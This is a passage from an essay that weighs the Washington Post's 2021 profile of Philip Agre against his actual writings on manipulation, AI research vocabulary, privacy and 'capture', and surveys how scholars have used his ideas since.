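Albergotti named no text for the fourth claim, that people would be unable to resist well-made disinformation. The closest passage among the writings discussed here is in *Net Presence* (1994). Agre noticed that people who receive a forwarded message cannot tell how many others have seen it, so someone can become widely known online without anyone knowing how widely. He hoped users would make this a force for community rather than another round of "public-issues manipulation and star-making machinery", as quoted in the text preserved by Elon University.

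So he was worried about manipulation, but he wrote about it as something that users could prevent. He also gave practical advice that would have little point if users were helpless. The publications listed on his home page include a guide to political alerts on the Internet, which also suggests what kinds of badly designed alerts people should not forward.

Events cannot settle the claim either. Taken literally, it is false if even one person sees through a well-made lie, and testing a weaker version would require a figure for how many people are taken in. Ball's scenario includes hundreds of AI personas that post for months, win the trust of protest groups and pass on what they learn. He thought existing language models could do this, but a scenario can't show how many protesters would be fooled.

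### AI and its assumptions

The fifth claim was that AI would serve dark purposes if nobody subjected it to moral and philosophical inquiry. Agre wanted such inquiry, but in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) he worried mostly about how AI researchers used words.

His main example was "planning". As a technical term, it refers to particular algorithms that put together a sequence of actions, but when applied to people it is loose enough to cover any orderly behaviour. So when a critic says that people do not run their lives by planning in the technical sense, researchers take the critic to mean that human behaviour has no order at all. Agre thought that the researchers' vocabulary had left them unable to imagine an alternative, and he did not accuse them of deceiving anyone.

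Agre also thought AI researchers confused representations with the things represented. Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, where a symbol in the computer's memory can contain everything that matters about the object it stands for. Researchers then treated everyday knowledge the same way, as a model of the world inside the head. Agre found a trace of this habit in Pengi, a program David Chapman wrote with some help from him. Pengi played a video game by a new kind of improvisation, but it still represented the game's world from above, as if it had no body or place in it.

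The damage Agre expected from all this was to research. Projects would run into difficulties, and researchers would be unable to see that their assumptions were the cause. He did mention that a place for criticism within the field would make moral discussion legitimate. He also recalled that the paper on Pengi became popular partly because American military strategy was shifting towards autonomous battlefield robots. He wondered whether military thinking had influenced him without his knowing it, but this was not a forecast of misuse.

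People have since used AI for purposes that most readers would call dark, as in the police platform in Xinjiang. But the claim was about what would happen if nobody subjected AI to moral inquiry, and philosophers and others have done a great deal of it. Events show at most that inquiry alone has not prevented misuse.

### What the revival left out

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* can help check for selective quotation of Agre. It holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. A professor and 65 undergraduates collected them for a study in 2003, so nobody chose Agre's entries to suit a profile written in 2021. The students' own preferences may still have affected the selection, and the database ends too early to be used to check the essay on face recognition.

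The most common sign of a prediction in the database is the word "will", but Agre tended to write "I hope", "maybe" and "we should". In May 1994, according to Elon University, he suggested that "maybe we can become more democratic" by learning to use e-mail in running organisations. In June, according to another Elon entry, he expected conflicts over what "privacy" ought to mean and urged readers to defend a broad sense of the word. In February he had asked whether the future would be "Home Shopping Channel the whole planet wide", and told readers that they could make the difference. He was trying to get people to change the outcome, which suggests he did not believe he already knew it.

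The entries also fit badly with the Post's headline about the dark side of the Internet. In July 1994, when Agre asked how computers might work without so much tracking, he gave the participatory design movement in Scandinavia and the Internet as examples. In February he had asked, "Is the future going to look like the Internet?" In the passage that Elon University preserves, he plainly hoped it would. He wanted regulation and technical standards that would let everyone produce material as well as consume it, and wanted to avoid monopolies.

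In May 1994, Agre wrote that mass advertising, flame wars and lawsuits were arriving on the network. He saw them as unfortunate in the same way as war and rudeness, not as invasions of a "pure, disembodied nirvana", according to the entry at Elon University.

Four years later he turned this into a criticism of the whole idea of cyberspace. *Yesterday's tomorrow* (Agre, 1998) begins with the trial of a young man who had e-mailed sixty Asian-American students, vowing to hunt them down and kill them. An expert witness for the defence called the message "a classic flame" that no reasonable person should find threatening, and the first jury could not agree. Agre thought the case showed what could happen when people treated the Internet as a separate place where events are not quite real. He compared this idea with the way Europeans had once projected their utopias onto America, and predicted that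 it would fade as the Internet became part of ordinary institutions. He was already asking where the borders of cyberspace would lie once cars and kitchen appliances ran Internet protocols. His prediction has held up better than several forecasts the profile credited to him.

The same essay contains a partial answer to the problem that concentrated platforms pose for the capture model. Agre noted that a technical standard tends to persist once enough people use it, which gives competition between standards "a winner-take-all character". But he did not conclude that a few companies would end up holding most of the data.

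Richard Sclove was more direct about commerce. "Cyberspace is going to finish what Wal-Mart started," he said in 1994, in a quotation that Elon University took from the *New York Times*, and he added that online shopping would put more small shops out of business. His prediction could have turned out wrong, although he gave no date and his comparison with Wal-Mart at most implied that a few online sellers would dominate. As a remedy, he and Jeffrey Scheuer proposed a modest tax on electronic home shopping to fund local community projects, in an essay of the same year that Elon University excerpts.

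## Whether Agre had been ignored, and what scholars have done with him since

The Post profile lists Agre's forecasts and then states flatly that no one listened. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a narrower complaint in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, a 2021 special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. He wrote that "most technologists and journalists" had long ignored what scholars of technology and society were telling them. Green wasn't writing about Agre, but his claim is easier to defend because it doesn't include scholars, a fair number of whom had read Agre. Whether engineers and companies did what Agre recommended and whether he changed any law or policy are separate questions.

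### Agre's readers before 2021

By August 1994 the Red Rock Eater list had 1,500 subscribers, a large audience for one professor's e-mails, and some readers were devoted to it. In *When I used to work*, on the blog A Whole Lotta Nothing, a former UCLA employee called the newsletters "amazing", wondered how Agre found the time to write them, and urged everyone to subscribe. Michael Travers, who had known Agre in graduate school at MIT, wrote a blog post about him in 2009, while Agre was missing. Travers thought Agre had essentially invented blogging by turning e-mail into a broadcast medium, although this had struck him as "slightly undemocratic" at the time. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masís, 2014) quotes the post at length, including the remark that Agre was "just ahead of the times". The *Post* reached much the same verdict in 2021.

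Agre's work on privacy was easy for scholars to find. MIT Press published *Technology and Privacy: The New Landscape*, the volume he edited with Rotenberg, and EPIC, the advocacy group that Rotenberg ran, listed it among Rotenberg's major publications. Noah Wardrip-Fruin and Nick Montfort reprinted the 1994 paper in *The New Media Reader* (2003), also from MIT Press. In 2019 Gekker and Hind called Agre's distinction between surveillance and capture "classic", which suggests that their colleagues already knew the paper. Hull applied the distinction to big data the same year.

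Most readers of the 1997 essay on critical technical practice were people who design software and study how others use it. Paul Dourish, a researcher in human-computer interaction, has a copy printed in 2006 among the class readings on his website. A computer science course at Pomona College included the essay in its papers in autumn 2020, a year before the profile. In *Critical Technical Awakenings*, an article in Green's special issue, Malik and Malik (2021) cite presentations on critical technical practice at the main human-computer interaction conference in 2004 and 2005. Phoebe Sengers, a computer scientist, took part in both, and a conversation with her about the idea opens Hertz's *Conversations in Critical Making*.

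In *Phoebe Sengers responds*, Sengers explains that engineers usually give their dreams for a technology as the reason for their work, without examining those dreams. Someone with a critical technical practice also has to ask why they want to build the technology and whether they should.

Masís devoted an essay to Agre's legacy, but he thought the work had "faded away" after Agre left academic life. He was mostly interested in Agre's claim that AI is "philosophy underneath". On this view, AI researchers inherit philosophical systems and try to make them work as programs. They get stuck where those systems have internal tensions, so a program's failure can teach them something about the philosophy. Masís admired this but objected to Agre's attempt to program what Heidegger called *Zuhandenheit*, the way a familiar tool is ready to hand when someone uses it. He argued that human existence has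 an open character that no program can reproduce, and that Agre had never quite stopped picturing people as machines. He discussed Agre's worries about privacy in two sentences of his introduction.

Citation counts also suggest a steady academic readership. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 216 citations of the 1994 paper by April 2026, or about seven a year since it appeared. Rankless' *Philip E. Agre*, which uses the OpenAlex database, lists about 2,100 citations across 39 papers. That total may be too high, because the page includes the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* among his journals, which suggests that the database has combined his record with that of a medical researcher with a similar name.

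Neither source gives yearly counts, so they don't show whether citations rose after August 2021. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Albergotti's profile, because Zuboff's book had already renewed the argument about surveillance in 2019, and many of the articles published in 2022 would have been under way before the profile appeared.

### Engineers and companies

AI researchers did follow Agre on situated planning, in which a program responds to its immediate circumstances. Sack, in *Warren Sack responds in turn*, writes that Agre's work with colleagues on this approach made "permanent changes to the field of AI". Researchers also noticed Pengi, the program that Chapman wrote with Agre's help.

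They paid much less attention to the criticism that went with it. Sack remarks that the people who call their own work a critical technical practice had all, at some point, left an AI laboratory or somewhere very like one. But Agre had wanted criticism to become part of the daily work inside the laboratory.

Malik and Malik concluded that his proposal had "largely languished" for two decades. A few people such as Sengers had kept it going, mostly in design and human-computer interaction, but it had made little headway in the more mathematical parts of computing. Malik and Malik gave as possible reasons that Agre had left academic life and that his essay never clearly said what a critical technical practice looks like. They also suggested that the practice may have been a poor outlet for people who had lost faith in their field, that there may have been too few such people, or, citing the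 Post profile, that Agre may have been ahead of his time. The essay's vagueness seems a better explanation, since engineers could hardly adopt a method without knowing what it involved.

None of this contradicts the profile if Albergotti meant that the people who built the Internet industry ignored Agre. Scholars can cite a paper 216 times without any company changing a product, and nothing in the evidence about Agre's readers suggests that Google or Facebook designed anything differently because of him.

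Green's account of how companies responded when the public turned against them also supports the profile here. After scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from millions of Facebook users, technology companies published ethical principles and set up advisory boards. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two of which dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. He feared that this kind of ethics would let companies call themselves ethical "without substantively altering their practices". If he was right, companies can take up the moral inquiry that Agre is supposed to have called for without changing much.

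But it is a little strange to say that companies ignored "Surveillance and Capture", because the paper is mainly an analysis and gave them few instructions. Agre made his clearest demand in the essay on face recognition, where he called for legislation.

### Law and policy

The local bans on face recognition came roughly two decades after Agre called for a broader one, and the resemblance alone does not show that anyone on a city council had read him. It is fair to say that his warnings about face recognition were ignored for the first twenty years.

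American law on privacy in general had taken a different course before Agre wrote about it. Ozer (2025) calls California's 1972 right to privacy, which protects people against both government and business, the last truly comprehensive privacy law passed in the United States. Ozer argues that the political energy for similar laws had been undermined by the mid-1970s. That left "notice and choice", under which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they accept or refuse. *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, likewise describes consumer privacy law as largely locked in this approach for 50 years, and gives websites' "I agree" buttons as an example.

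Notice and choice does little for the courier with the scanner, who has already been notified and has agreed. The capture model therefore gave lawmakers good reason to doubt this remedy, which they had chosen some twenty years before Agre published the model, but they kept it.

Agre's co-editor, Marc Rotenberg, had more success with regulators. According to Privacy Conference 2018's *Marc Rotenberg*, EPIC initiated the complaint that led to the Federal Trade Commission's 2011 consent order with Facebook. Rotenberg's own experience therefore fits slightly awkwardly with the claim that everyone ignored "people like Phil", although one order against one company is a modest result and nothing connects it to Agre's writing.

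### Scholarly work since the profile

Malik and Malik submitted their article on 20 May 2021, almost three months before the Post profile appeared, so the profile cannot have prompted their interest in Agre. They must have added their citation of the profile during revision, before the journal accepted the article on 8 December.

Malik and Malik study how technical people come to see the limits of a purely technical view, which Agre had described as beginning to "wake up". They compare Agre with two other computer scientists. Kentaro Toyama oversaw at least ten educational technology projects for Microsoft in India and found that gadgets never made up for a lack of good teachers. Phil Rogaway, a cryptographer, began to question his field in 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how little privacy ordinary people had online. Most of Rogaway's colleagues thought the disclosures had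 nothing to do with them. Malik and Malik infer from this and similar cases that evidence alone does not wake anybody up.

Malik and Malik turned to research on adult education for a fuller explanation. Mezirow, who studied women returning to college in mid-life, described ten stages of personal change that begin with a "disorienting dilemma". At the fourth stage, people recognise that others share their discontent. Malik and Malik found this stage missing from all three men's accounts, and they recommended building communities so that the next person would not have to go through the change alone.

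They also thought Agre's awakening was incomplete. He had learned to respect philosophy and social science, which are also elite forms of knowledge, but not what people learn from experience. This is a reasonable criticism of the 1997 essay but less fair to Agre's work as a whole, as Malik and Malik partly allowed when they said the essay might not reflect everything he had experienced. In 1994 he had held up as an example the Scandinavian participatory design movement, which involves workers in designing the systems they will use.

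Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, used critical technical practice as their overall method. They examined an app that predicts menstrual cycles (Clue), a fitness app that adjusts a user's social environment to motivate them, and a ring that classifies its wearer's state of well-being (Oura). Drawing partly on their own experience as users, they looked for places where the technology broke down in daily life. They traced these breakdowns to assumptions in the machine learning models, for example that bodies are regular or that a person is either healthy or ill, and proposed alternatives, such as models that start from irregular cycles.

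Zhu and colleagues also list many earlier uses of Agre's approach, including an audit of emotion-classifying software and proposals for decolonial machine learning. "Languished" therefore seems too gloomy a word for how the approach fared in human-computer interaction, though it may fit other areas of computing.

These apps collect the kind of intimate information that the profile's second claim is about. But Zhu and colleagues draw on Agre's critique of AI rather than his work on privacy. They use it to question how a model represents the body, not who ends up with the data. An app that expects a regular cycle has trouble representing an irregular one, just as the parcel firm's computer cannot represent a parcel left with a neighbour.

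*AI Sprints* (Berry 2025) stays closer to the vocabulary of Agre's 1994 paper. An AI sprint is a short, intensive research session in which a scholar works with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Berry suggests that these models shift the "grammar of action", because researchers can now ask a question in ordinary language instead of having to translate it into a procedure. He also uses "capture" in both of Agre's senses, taking in data and creating the categories that the data must fit.

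Berry warns that researchers may accept a model's categories without noticing. In his example, a researcher asks a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes and gets back "job insecurity", "financial stress" and "wellbeing". These themes sound sensible, but they may come from management documents in the training data and leave out questions of power. In Agre's terms, the researcher no longer has to choose from a fixed menu on the screen, but is now using another set of fixed categories, supplied by the model. Berry uses Agre's idea of capture to advise scholars on their own methods, rather than as a forecast.

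The 1997 essay also reached a wider public when an essay in *Boston Review* quoted it in December 2024. Malik and Malik cite the Post profile only for the suggestion that Agre was ahead of his time. Berry, like Zhu and colleagues, introduces him through his concepts and does not retell Albergotti's story. Academic writers since 2021 have thus been more interested in Agre's criticism of AI's methods than in his forecasts about surveillance. Even Malik and Malik's article, which begins with Agre, brings up mass surveillance through Rogaway.
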